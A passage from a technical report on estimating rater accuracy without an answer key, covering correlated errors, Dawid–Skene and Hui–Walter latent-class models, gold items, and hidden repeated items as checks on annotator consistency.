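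High agreement is even harder to interpret without an answer key. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The software recorded when each student labelled each tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
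| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

This version of kappa assumes that raters answering by chance would use the five labels equally often. A kappa of 0.98 therefore means that two students agreed on about 98% of tweets, and 0.65 means about 72%.

Abdulmumin and colleagues think that students who labelled a tweet at nearly the same time had similar energy levels and interpreted borderline cases similarly. They also suspect fatigue. Agreement fell over the project as they spread their work over more days, and two students began to give longer runs of the same label. If fatigue is the explanation, the labels made close together are better.

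The same figures would result if the students had influenced one another. For 901 tweets, the students entered their labels within a minute of one another. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds at the start to under 9 seconds later, so if they went through the tweets in the same order, they were within about three to seven tweets of each other. They may have been sitting together. According to the paper, they worked independently and couldn't see one another's labels, but we can't tell from the timestamps whether they talked. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that raters complete each batch within a set period. That would probably raise agreement, but only a comparison with known answers could show whether it also raised accuracy.

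### How to detect and reduce shared errors

The most direct test for shared errors is to give several raters the same gold items and count how often they are wrong together. Suppose two raters judge 200 gold items and each gets 60 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 18. If they are both wrong on 39, the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.5. They agree on 158 items but are right on only 119 of those, so their agreed answers are 75% accurate. The gold items must be as hard as the ordinary work, because if raters make no mistakes on easy items, the test can't show which mistakes they share. Without gold items, experts can check a random sample of the agreed answers instead.

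φ is best calculated separately for faulty and sound items, because combining them can make independent errors look correlated. The last section's two raters each missed 40% of faulty answers and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. Their errors are independent within each group, but their overall φ is 0.11.

Choosing raters with different training and backgrounds should reduce the overlap in their errors, but an organisation has to check that it does. Li and colleagues found that a panel of nine AI judges from nine different providers was barely more diverse than nine judges picked at random. Measuring the overlap directly worked better. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with individually weaker models that made different mistakes. In all eight tests, they found a more diverse panel whose majority vote was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage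 points more accurate. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller.

To limit shared errors, raters shouldn't see earlier labels or discuss items until they have submitted their own labels. If each rater gets the items in a different random order, they can't easily compare answers as they go, and they won't all be tired when they reach the same item. When the task is to choose between two replies, showing them in the opposite order to half of the raters turns a shared preference for the first reply into visible disagreement. It also helps to ask raters for a new answer instead of asking them to approve an existing one. Yang and colleagues show that, under some conditions, a new label can distinguish a correct answer from a shared bias when further reviews of the old label can't.

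## Statistical models that infer truth and error rates together

We can't tell how accurate two raters are from how often they agree, because we don't know how many mistakes they share. With a third rater, we can estimate each rater's accuracy from who agrees with whom, provided that the raters' errors are independent. Latent-class models extend this idea to more raters and more complicated errors. They treat the true answers as unobserved and estimate them together with the raters' error rates.

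### Three raters and three agreement rates

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same yes-or-no items. Each is as likely to err on a faulty item as on a sound one, and their errors are independent. Ana has accuracy a and Ben has accuracy b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubling this and subtracting one gives a simpler equation:

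2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Ana's margin is her accuracy minus her error rate, or 2a − 1. The margin is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who flips a coin. For each pair of raters, 2A − 1 is the product of their two margins.

| Pair | Agreement (A) | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 80% | 0.60 |
| Ana and Carla | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ben and Carla | 68% | 0.36 |

Multiplying the two products that include Ana's margin and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of her margin, because Ben's and Carla's margins cancel: 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.80. Her margin is therefore 0.894, and her accuracy is (1 + 0.894) / 2, or about 95%. The same steps give about 84% for Ben and 77% for Carla. Without Carla's answers, there would be one equation and two unknowns.

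Even with three raters, a second solution remains. Accuracies of 5%, 16% and 23% would make every margin negative but leave the products unchanged. To choose between the two solutions, we have to assume that most raters are right more often than wrong. We can still do so with one bad rater. If Carla were right only 23% of the time, she would agree with Ana on 26% of items and with Ben on 32%, and would stand out as the exception. But Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a model can't separate true answers from false ones if too many raters are usually wrong.

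The calculation is also sensitive to chance. With 200 items, the standard error of Ben and Carla's agreement rate is 3.3 percentage points, so they could easily have agreed on 64% of items instead of 68%. Ana's estimated accuracy would then have been 101%.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Many raters miss faults more often than they raise false alarms, and many tasks have more than two possible answers. Dawid and Skene published a model in 1979 that allows for both. They applied it to four-point ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery, which anaesthetists had made using a standard form. One anaesthetist rated the forms three times, several weeks apart.

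Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model in modern notation. It has two sets of unknowns. The class frequencies, π, are the shares of items that truly belong to each class. The other set is a confusion matrix for each rater, which gives the probability of each answer for each true class. For a yes-or-no task, the matrix contains the rater's sensitivity, miss rate, false-alarm rate and specificity. The model assumes conditional independence, so the probability of the answers that an item received is

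sum over classes k of: πₖ × (product over raters of the probability of each rater's answer when the true class is k)

Multiplying these probabilities over all the items gives the likelihood, and the best estimates are the ones that make it as large as possible.

If we knew the true classes, we could find each rater's error rates by counting. If we knew the error rates, we could calculate which class each item probably belongs to. Since we know neither, the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between the two calculations:

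1. Treat the current labels as the truth, and count how often each class occurs and how often each rater gives each answer. An item that is 70% likely to be faulty counts as 0.7 of a faulty item and 0.3 of a sound one.
2. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to each class. For class k, this is πₖ times the product of the probabilities of the raters' answers, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the classes.

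The probabilities from step 2 become the labels for the next round, and the algorithm stops when the estimates no longer change.

Step 2 can overrule a majority. Put in terms of faulty answers, an example from Passonneau and Carpenter has a prevalence of 20% and three raters. The first catches 75% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 40% of sound ones. The figures are 65% and 30% for the second rater, and 90% and 20% for the third. Suppose the first two flag an answer and the third passes it. The two quantities to compare are

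faulty: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

sound: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The chance that the answer is faulty is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. The chance is low because faulty answers are rare, the two raters who flagged this one raise many false alarms, and the third rater, who did not flag it, seldom misses a fault.

### One round by hand

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge 1,000 answers, with the following results.

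| Flagged by | Answers | Majority label | Chance of being faulty after one round | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 225 | Faulty | 99% | 98% |
| Ana and one other | 210 | Faulty | 87% | 90% |
| Ben and Carla only | 65 | Faulty | 68% | 38% |
| Ana only | 65 | Sound | 32% | 62% |
| Ben only or Carla only | 210 | Sound | 13% | 10% |
| Nobody | 225 | Sound | 1% | 2% |

Ben and Carla have the same numbers, so each is the "one other" for 105 answers.

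The majority vote labels 500 answers faulty and 500 sound. Ana flagged 435 of the faulty ones and 65 of the sound ones, so the first estimates of her sensitivity and false-alarm rate are 87% and 13%. Ben and Carla each have an estimated sensitivity of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 21%.

Now take the 65 answers that only Ana flagged. The majority vote treats them as certainly sound, but step 2 gives

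faulty: 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0192

sound: 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.0406

Such an answer therefore has a 32% chance of being faulty. In the next count, the 65 answers count as about 21 faulty and 44 sound. Recounting all the groups this way gives an estimated accuracy of 85% for Ana and 74% for the other two.

After six rounds, the estimates are 87%, 71% and 71%, and they need dozens more rounds to get close to their final values of 90%, 70% and 70%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". In this example, the three-rater formula gives the same values directly from agreement rates of 66%, 66% and 58%, because each rater has the same error rate on faulty and sound answers. The model labels an answer faulty even if only Ana flagged it, because the final error rates make it more likely to be faulty than sound. If the model is correct, its labels are 90% accurate, compared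 with 87% for the majority vote.

When raters have judged few items, the algorithm often estimates some probabilities as exactly 0 or 1. Pullin and colleagues note that this happened in Dawid and Skene's original results, and consider such estimates implausible. With four classes, each anaesthetist had 12 separate error rates to estimate from only 45 patients. An estimate of zero is also risky because one rater's answer can then rule out a class, whatever the other raters said.

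Pullin and colleagues avoid this by adding prior information. By default, their software starts roughly as if each rater had already judged eight items of each true class and got 60% of them right. If a rater then gets 10 out of 10 faulty items right, her estimated sensitivity is (10 + 4.8) / (10 + 8), or 82%, instead of 100%. A related version of the model pulls each rater's error rates towards those of the group.

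### Two raters and two populations

Hui and Walter's 1980 design needs only two raters, but they must judge items from two populations with different prevalences. As Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick explain in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* (2018), the two raters' judgments sort each population into four groups, which gives three independent numbers per population and six in total. This is enough to estimate the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

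Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 1,000 answers from a strong AI system and the same 1,000 from a weak one.

| | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 128 | 344 |
| Only Ana flags it | 112 | 176 |
| Only Ben flags it | 172 | 156 |
| Neither flags it | 588 | 324 |

Ana flags 24% of the strong system's answers and 52% of the weak one's, a rise of 0.28. Ben flags 30% and 50%, a rise of 0.20. Each rise equals the difference in prevalence between the two systems multiplied by the amount by which the rater's sensitivity exceeds their false-alarm rate.

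Ana and Ben also flag the same answers more often than they would if their flags were unrelated. The excess is 0.128 − 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.056 for the strong system and 0.344 − 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.084 for the weak one. If their errors are conditionally independent, the excess equals p(1 − p)(s₁ − f₁)(s₂ − f₂), where p is the prevalence, s₁ and s₂ are the two raters' sensitivities, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-alarm rates.

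Dividing each excess by the product of the two rises, 0.28 × 0.20 = 0.056, cancels everything about the raters. With p₁ for the strong system's prevalence and p₂ for the weak one's, this leaves

p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)² = 1

p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² = 1.5

The solution is a prevalence of 20% for the strong system and 60% for the weak one. A mirror-image solution, with prevalences of 80% and 40%, has both raters doing worse than chance. In the first solution, the prevalences differ by 0.40, so Ana's sensitivity minus her false-alarm rate is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. Her false-alarm rate is then 0.24 − 0.20 × 0.70 = 10%, and her sensitivity is 80%. Ben's false-alarm rate is 20%, and his sensitivity is 70%.

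If the prevalences were equal, neither flag rate would rise and the calculation would divide by zero. If the prevalences were close, small random differences would change the result a lot.

The raters' error rates must also be the same in both populations, which is doubtful here because a strong system's faults are likely to be subtler. Suppose Ana catches only 60% of the strong system's faults and Ben only 50%, and everything else is as before. The method would then estimate that 8% of the strong system's answers are faulty, instead of the true 20%. The data would not reveal the mistake, because six unknowns can fit six numbers exactly. A third population would make it possible to check the fit, because it would add three numbers and only one new unknown.

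### How much better than a majority vote?

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared the Dawid–Skene model with majority voting on simulated data. In each of 60 runs, 12 annotators labelled 1,500 yes-or-no items. Five annotators were experts with accuracies of 85% to 97%, five were mediocre (58% to 72%), and two were "adversarial" (35% to 50%). Beskorovainyi also tried replacing the two worst annotators with mediocre ones, and making every annotator 10 percentage points less accurate on items whose true label was yes and 10 points more accurate on those whose true label was no.

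| Annotators | Majority, 3 votes per item | Model, 3 votes | Majority, 7 votes | Model, 7 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 81.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| No adversarial annotators | 85.4% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| Errors depend on the true class | 79.4% | 88.1% | 86.8% | 97.5% |

The model's labels were 6 to 7 points more accurate than the majority's with the original mix, and 8.7 to 10.8 points more accurate when errors depended on the class. If most annotators tend to miss positives, the majority misses them too, but the model treats a "yes" from such annotators as stronger evidence than a "no".

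A simpler method did little better than majority voting. It gave each annotator a weight, capped at 2, that rose by 0.1 when they agreed with the consensus and fell by 0.1 when they didn't. Anyone who agreed more often than not eventually reached the cap, so experts and mediocre annotators ended with the same weight.

These gains are probably close to the best the model can achieve, because the simulated annotators made their errors independently, as the model assumes, and each judged hundreds of items. Conditions can be much less favourable with real panels. Models of this kind helped little with Kohli's nine AI judges, whose errors were correlated.

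Without an answer key, researchers cannot easily tell how much a model helps with real raters. Passonneau and Carpenter had online workers choose the meaning of 45 words in context, with up to 25 workers per sentence. The model assigned most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. But the model assumes that workers err independently, so its certainty is too high if many of them make the same mistake.

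Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use the same kind of model to rank AI systems from human ratings. They average the probabilities that a system's answers are correct instead of choosing a label for each answer, so an answer that is 62% likely to be faulty counts as 0.38 of a correct one. They report that the resulting rankings change less than majority-vote rankings when some annotators are left out, though a stable ranking can still be wrong.

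### What happens when errors are not independent

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are each 80% accurate. Ben's and Carla's errors have a correlation of 0.5, and Ana's are independent of both. Ben and Carla then agree on 84% of items, while Ana agrees with each of them on 68%. Because Ben and Carla share mistakes, the three-rater formula overestimates their accuracy at 91% and underestimates Ana's at 72%.

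Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found a similar effect in simulations of 500 patients, half of them infected, who each took five tests. Four were similar blood tests, and the fifth was a laboratory culture whose errors were independent of theirs. Every test had a typical sensitivity of 65%, and specificity was 90% for the blood tests and 99% for the culture. Keddie and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for each pattern of dependence and fitted several models to each dataset.

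When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, the main error of a model that assumed independence was to underestimate the culture's specificity. Its 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value in only 8% of the datasets, probably because the model counted infections that the culture detected and all four blood tests missed as false positives. Its intervals for the blood tests' sensitivities were also too narrow, and contained the true value about 80% of the time. The intervals from a model that allowed for the dependence contained the true values about 95% of the time or more.

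Treating the culture as a perfect reference gave worse estimates than even a flawed latent-class model. It made the blood tests' specificities appear 10 to 20 points too low, and the 95% intervals never contained the true values, whether or not the tests were dependent. The culture misses 35% of infections, so when a blood test correctly detects one of these, the result looks like a false alarm. If the tests' errors are independent, this makes a specificity of 90% appear to be about 76%.

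The choice of model also matters with real data. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the results of five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, on 320 patients in Thailand. The estimated sensitivity of one test, bacterial culture, ranged from 60% to 74%, depending on which dependence between tests the model allowed.

### Allowing for shared errors

The obvious remedy is to model the dependence. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested log-linear models, which add a term for each pair of tests that may be dependent. The term raises or lowers the probability that both tests are positive, separately for infected and healthy people. The researchers simulated 500, 2,000 or 5,000 patients, using patterns of dependence from studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, along with Keddie and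 colleagues' most complex pattern.

When the researchers specified which pairs of tests were dependent, 98% of the model fits converged on stable estimates. These estimates were generally much less biased than those from a model that assumed independence. Larger samples usually reduced the remaining bias, but they did little to reduce the bias from assuming independence. Even the correct model needed a lot of data. With 2,000 patients in the tuberculosis scenario, it overestimated one test's sensitivity by about 7 percentage points on average.

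If nobody knows which pairs of tests have correlated errors, the model can include a term for every pair, with priors that pull unneeded terms towards zero. This worked about as well as knowing the pairs when errors were correlated only among infected patients and the model was restricted to correlations in that group. In the complex scenario, where errors were correlated among both infected and healthy patients, only 78% of the fits converged. With 5,000 patients, the share was between 43% and 59%. Five tests form 10 pairs, so modelling both groups adds 20 terms to the 11 basic unknowns. The total is 31 unknowns, and five yes-or-no tests provide only 31 independent frequencies.

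Analysts often look for dependent pairs by fitting a model that assumes independence and checking which pairs' agreement it predicts badly. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) shows that this is unreliable. The study simulated 504 combinations of conditions with four tests, of which only the first two were dependent. A standard pairwise check flagged the dependent pair 12% of the time and the third and fourth tests, which were independent, 65% of the time.

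The check points to the wrong pair because the model adjusts its estimates to fit the strongest agreement. In one scenario, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The two dependent tests agreed on 87% of patients, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The model matched the 87% almost exactly by overestimating the sensitivities of the dependent tests. It then predicted that the other two tests would agree on only 79% of patients. Because they actually agreed on 82%, they appeared to be the dependent pair.

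Checks of overall fit did better, but they still missed the problem in about a quarter to a third of the datasets. With three raters and one population, these checks cannot detect the problem, because the model has as many unknowns as the data have independent frequencies. In the example where Ben and Carla share mistakes, the wrong accuracies fit the data exactly.

Collecting more data without changing the model can make the results more misleading. In the 2024 simulations, the 95% intervals for the dependent tests' sensitivities contained the true values about 18% of the time overall, but only about 5% of the time with 5,000 patients, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong values. The bias almost disappeared in some scenarios where the two independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones. A panel with two very good raters who work differently from the rest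 is therefore safer than a large panel of similar raters.

An organisation usually has to use what it knows about its raters, such as who trained together or which AI judges come from the same developer, to decide which errors may be correlated. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between tests among infected patients even when it is uncertain, because this barely reduced precision in their simulations. However, they specified which four tests might be dependent and assumed that the dependence was equally strong among all four. An organisation that knows less about its raters should expect more of the problems that Okkaoglu and colleagues had in 2026.

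### Adding a few known answers

These models can easily include gold items, which have known answers. The EM algorithm fixes the probability of each gold item's correct class at 100% and estimates only the remaining unknowns. The known answers also rule out the mirror-image solution, so we no longer have to assume that most raters are mostly right.

Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, measured how much known answers help. They simulated five imperfect tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and varied the number of people tested (250 or 1,000), the share infected (8% or 40%) and the share whose true status was known (none, 20% or half).

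The results were worst with 250 people, 8% infected, correlated errors and no known answers. The average bias in the estimated sensitivities ranged from 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high. In individual datasets, the estimated prevalence could be as high as 37.5%. The sensitivity estimates depend on only about 20 infected people, and the model has to infer who they are from the same tests it is evaluating. Specificity was easier to estimate because about 230 people were healthy.

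Knowing the true status of 20% of the people reduced the bias in the sensitivity estimates to at most about 10 points in the small samples, and to a potentially negligible amount with 1,000 people. When the true status of half the people was known, the specificity estimates had little bias whichever model the researchers fitted. Using the wrong model biased the sensitivity estimates much less than not knowing anyone's true status did. An organisation with limited time may therefore gain more from having experts check some items than from refining its model of how errors are correlated.

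Rydevik and colleagues suggest a way to combine a small set of known answers with a large set of unknown ones. They were planning a trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated cattle, which would be worth using only if its specificity was at least 99.85%. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 2,000 animals known to be healthy, with no false alarms. They propose a small study of animals whose status is known, followed by a Hui–Walter study of many more. The first study's results serve as prior information for the second, so each can be smaller than it would need to be alone. But because the required specificity is so close to 100%, the trial still needs a very large number of animals, and their simulations used between 10,000 and 100,000.

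## Asking the same rater twice

An organisation that has only one rater and no answer key can ask her to judge some of the same items again. If an item has one right answer and she changes hers, she was wrong at least once. This test can't detect mistakes she makes both times, which may be most of her mistakes.

### Setting up the test

The organisation takes a random sample of items the rater has already judged and mixes them into her later work without telling her. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats in a study of the phrase "rather than", which is about seven times as common in recent papers on language processing as it was in 2019. Two of the researchers labelled each of 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They worked in two batches, and 40 early items in each batch came back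 later under new identifiers, so each annotator judged 80 items twice.

The repeats should come late enough for the rater to have forgotten her first answers. The right delay depends on the task, since she may soon confuse hundreds of similar sentences but can remember a striking case for months. She also shouldn't get feedback or new instructions in between, because they might change her answers.

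When the items are pairs of replies, a random half of the repeats should show the two replies in reverse order. Suppose an annotator picks whichever reply comes first on 30% of pairs and has a settled preference on the rest. If the order stays the same, she repeats every choice and looks consistent. If the order is reversed, she switches on 30% of pairs. Comparing the two halves separates the effect of order from other inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise treat consistency over time and consistency under reversed order as separate checks.

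### What a changed answer proves

Suppose a rater judges 200 yes-or-no items twice and changes her answer on 36 of them, or 18%. One of her two answers to each of those items was wrong, so her 400 answers contain at least 36 mistakes, an error rate of at least 9%. In general,

average error rate over the two passes = C/2 + W

where C is the share of items on which she changed her answer and W is the share she got wrong both times. The organisation can count C but not W, so all it knows is that the error rate is at least C/2. This is the same bound as for two different raters who disagree, and it too holds for any number of possible answers. With 36 changes in 200 items, the Wilson interval for C runs from 13% to 24%, so the floor itself could be as low as 7%.

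A rater's error rate can be far above this floor. Suppose Dana has a 90% chance of being right on each item. Erik has a 90% chance on 70% of the items but a 10% chance on the other 30%, perhaps because he has misread an instruction. If each judges 1,000 items twice without remembering their first answers, the average results are as follows.

| | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 810 | 570 |
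| Changed answer | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong both times | 10 | 250 |
| Same answer both times | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 66% |

How often a rater changes her answers when she labels the same items twice limits how accurate she can be. If each item has two possible answers, her chance of being right on a given item is p each time, and her two answers are independent, then she changes her answer with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all items, this can't exceed 2a(1 − a), where a is her overall accuracy. A rater who changes 18% of her answers can therefore be at most 90% accurate. Consistency doesn't give a useful lower limit on accuracy, because a rater who gets nearly everything wrong can be just as consistent.

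Asking more often doesn't solve the problem. If Dana and Erik judged every item five times and the organisation used each rater's most common answer for each item, Dana's accuracy would rise to 99%, but Erik's only to 70%. Having experts check some of the repeated answers works much better. About 30% of the answers that Erik gave twice are wrong, compared with about 1% of Dana's, so an expert who checked a random 50 from each rater would find about 15 mistakes by Erik and probably one or none by Dana.

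Even near-perfect consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), Pizzorno describes correcting a computer's grammatical analyses of medieval inventories from Marseille. The inventories are so repetitive that 64 sequences of words appeared in more than one round of work, weeks or months apart. Of 286 words judged more than once, 284 got the same part of speech again, so the disagreements show only that the error rate is at least 0.35%. Pizzorno warns that stock phrases are the easiest material to treat consistently, and that a second annotator might have made different choices. The computer may also have repeated a mistake that the annotator overlooked both times.

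A misunderstood standard has the same effect as Erik's misread instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her answers may hardly change from one occasion to the next, even if the organisation meant something else by the word.

### When the answer is a preference

When a rater says which of two replies she prefers, an error is a departure from her own settled choice. If she has such a choice and it stays the same, then whenever her two answers differ, at least one is an error, so the floor of C/2 applies.

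*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer chatbot replies that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs (68%). They repeated 34 of 46 initially strong preferences (73.9%) and 17 of 29 initially slight ones (58.6%).

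The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too inconsistent and tested their models only on strong ones. Slight preferences may plausibly be less stable, but a gap of 15 points could easily arise by chance with so few comparisons, all from ten people. Some of the 24 changes may also have been from a preference to "about the same", which was one of the options.

If every change counts as a departure from a settled choice, the average rate of departure is at least 16%. It would be 20% if the participants had a settled choice on every pair and were equally likely to depart from it each time. But the same 68% would result if they had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest. An error rate would then be meaningless for most pairs, because there would be no settled choice to depart from.

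Zamaraeva and colleagues also asked about personal reactions, and their two annotators kept 61 and 67 of their 80 labels. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Only 7 of the first annotator's changes and 2 of the second's were into or out of "annoying". The first annotator's use of "annoying" is less stable than 7 changes in 80 suggests, because that annotator found only about 9% of uses annoying, and someone who gave that label to 9% of items at random each time would change only about 13 of 80.

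### Similar prompts are not repeats

Most preference datasets contain few exact repeats, so researchers sometimes look for near-repeats instead. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is, both on a scale of about 100 points. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, and found this in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

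These figures are not retest rates. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, and in only 44 of those did both replies come from the same model. In more than half of the pairs, people were scoring a different reply and may have had good reason to score it differently. Some scores changed a lot even among the 44 exact repeats. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But these pairs were in the sample because their scores differed, so they can't show how often people change their scores.

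Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, and in four of the seven pairs of prompts, one request was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points. These three pairs are better evidence of inconsistency than the other four, but the differences reflect sensitivity to wording as well as change over time.

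Removing inconsistent raters can shift the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, since an annotator who gives every prompt a score of 100 is perfectly consistent.

### Using repeats to monitor care

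Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose hidden repeats as a way to monitor people who label preferences. In their model, as in the one for golden questions, an annotator considers a share η (eta) of the pairs carefully and guesses on the others. When she guesses, her two answers match half the time. When she is careful, they differ with probability δ/2 (delta over two), because even careful people sometimes change their minds. Therefore

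chance of giving the same answer twice = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Suppose she repeats 82 of 100 choices, and careful annotators are known to change 5% of theirs, so δ is 0.1. Solving for η gives 0.64 / 0.9, which means she was careful on about 71% of pairs. Sampling error alone makes this estimate very uncertain, with an interval from about 52% to 85%. The estimate also depends on δ, which the company has to get from another source. If δ were 0.2, the same 82 repeats would mean she was careful on 80% of pairs.

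The model also assumes that she is careful about a pair both times or neither time. If her attention instead lapses independently each time, the chance of a match is 1/2 + η²/2 when δ is zero. If she repeated 82% of her choices, she would then have been careful 80% of the time, rather than the 64% given by the original formula.

The usual alternative is to compare her choices with an expert's. The difficulty is that a careful annotator may legitimately disagree with the expert. Liu and colleagues give the chance that they match as

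1/2 + ηc/2

where c measures how strongly their preferences align. For a pair on which careful annotators would choose the first reply with probability p and the expert would choose it with probability pₑ, c is 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2), and the company averages this over all the pairs. If both probabilities are 90%, c is 0.64. If both are 60%, it is only 0.04, and a careful annotator will match the expert barely more often than someone who guesses.

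Self-consistency is more informative than expert comparison when 1 − δ is greater than c, because the number of checks needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − δ)² for repeats and 1/c² for expert comparisons. With δ at 0.1, the company would need about twice as many expert comparisons as repeats when both probabilities are 90%, and about 500 times as many when they are 60%. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of four real preference datasets, an expert would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator to tell careful annotators from careless ones, even under optimistic assumptions. The fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, would require far fewer.

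The advantage of repeats depends on careful people rarely changing their minds. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 26% of their strong preferences. If they were all fully careful, δ would be about 0.52 for those preferences, and comparison with an expert would be more informative whenever c was above 1 − δ, or 0.48. For their slight preferences, 1 − δ would be only about 0.17. Liu and colleagues use one δ for all pairs, but careful people may well waver more on close pairs, where repeats are supposed to have the greatest advantage.

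Even with the right δ, the method estimates how careful an annotator is, not how often they are correct. An annotator who always chooses the longer reply will get a perfect score. If a bonus depends on consistency, annotators can easily earn it by following such a rule.

### Memory, learning and drift

Memory makes raters look more consistent than they are. If Dana remembers her first answer to half of the repeated items and repeats it, she will change 9% of her answers instead of 18%. An organisation that assumed independent answers would estimate her accuracy at 95% instead of 90%. The floor of C/2 on her error rate would fall to 4.5%, which is still valid but less informative.

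Learning has the opposite effect. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues had 25 people look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch. The group assigned almost the same number of labels both times (1,821 and 1,816), but on average kept only 65% of the labels for each technique.

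Momentary slips should go in both directions about equally often. Here, the technique "liking" became 25% less common between the two rounds, "labeling" became 46% more common, and the most frequent substitution was from "liking" to "labeling". The annotators had probably changed how they told the two apart. If they had learned to distinguish them correctly, their average error rate over the two rounds would overstate their current one.

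Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators became more competent, partly because AI models learned slightly better from the later labels. When they gave one model 30 labelled examples, its score rose from 0.521 with the early labels to 0.536 with the later ones, where 1 is a perfect match with the test labels. But the same annotators produced the test labels, after a session held to clarify the task following the first round. The later labels also came after that session, so they may have matched the test labels better even if they were no more accurate.

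A change to the organisation's official guidelines between the two rounds is a more serious problem, because a rater can then give different answers and be right both times. The rate at which raters disagree with themselves is then no longer a floor on their error rate.

Hidden repeats can reveal gradual drift, but only over the period they cover. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, the first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which is no sign of drift. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away, but two changes would go in the same direction by chance half the time. Yet the second annotator found 5.6% of 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The repeats couldn't show whether the annotator's standard had changed between batches, because both showings of each item were in the same batch.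 Repeating some items from the first batch in the second would have tested this directly.

Over long periods, some parts of a judgment can be much more stable than others. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "exchange". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. Unfamiliarity with the categories can't explain the changes, because the expert had devised them.

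In two of the myths, the expert used the same function in both rounds but started it slightly earlier or later about twice as often as chance would predict. One such shift can change the labels of many consecutive lines, so those lines shouldn't count as separate changes. These results come from one reader, and because the task has no right answers, they show that the labels were unstable but not that any were wrong.

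### Separating momentary noise from stable differences

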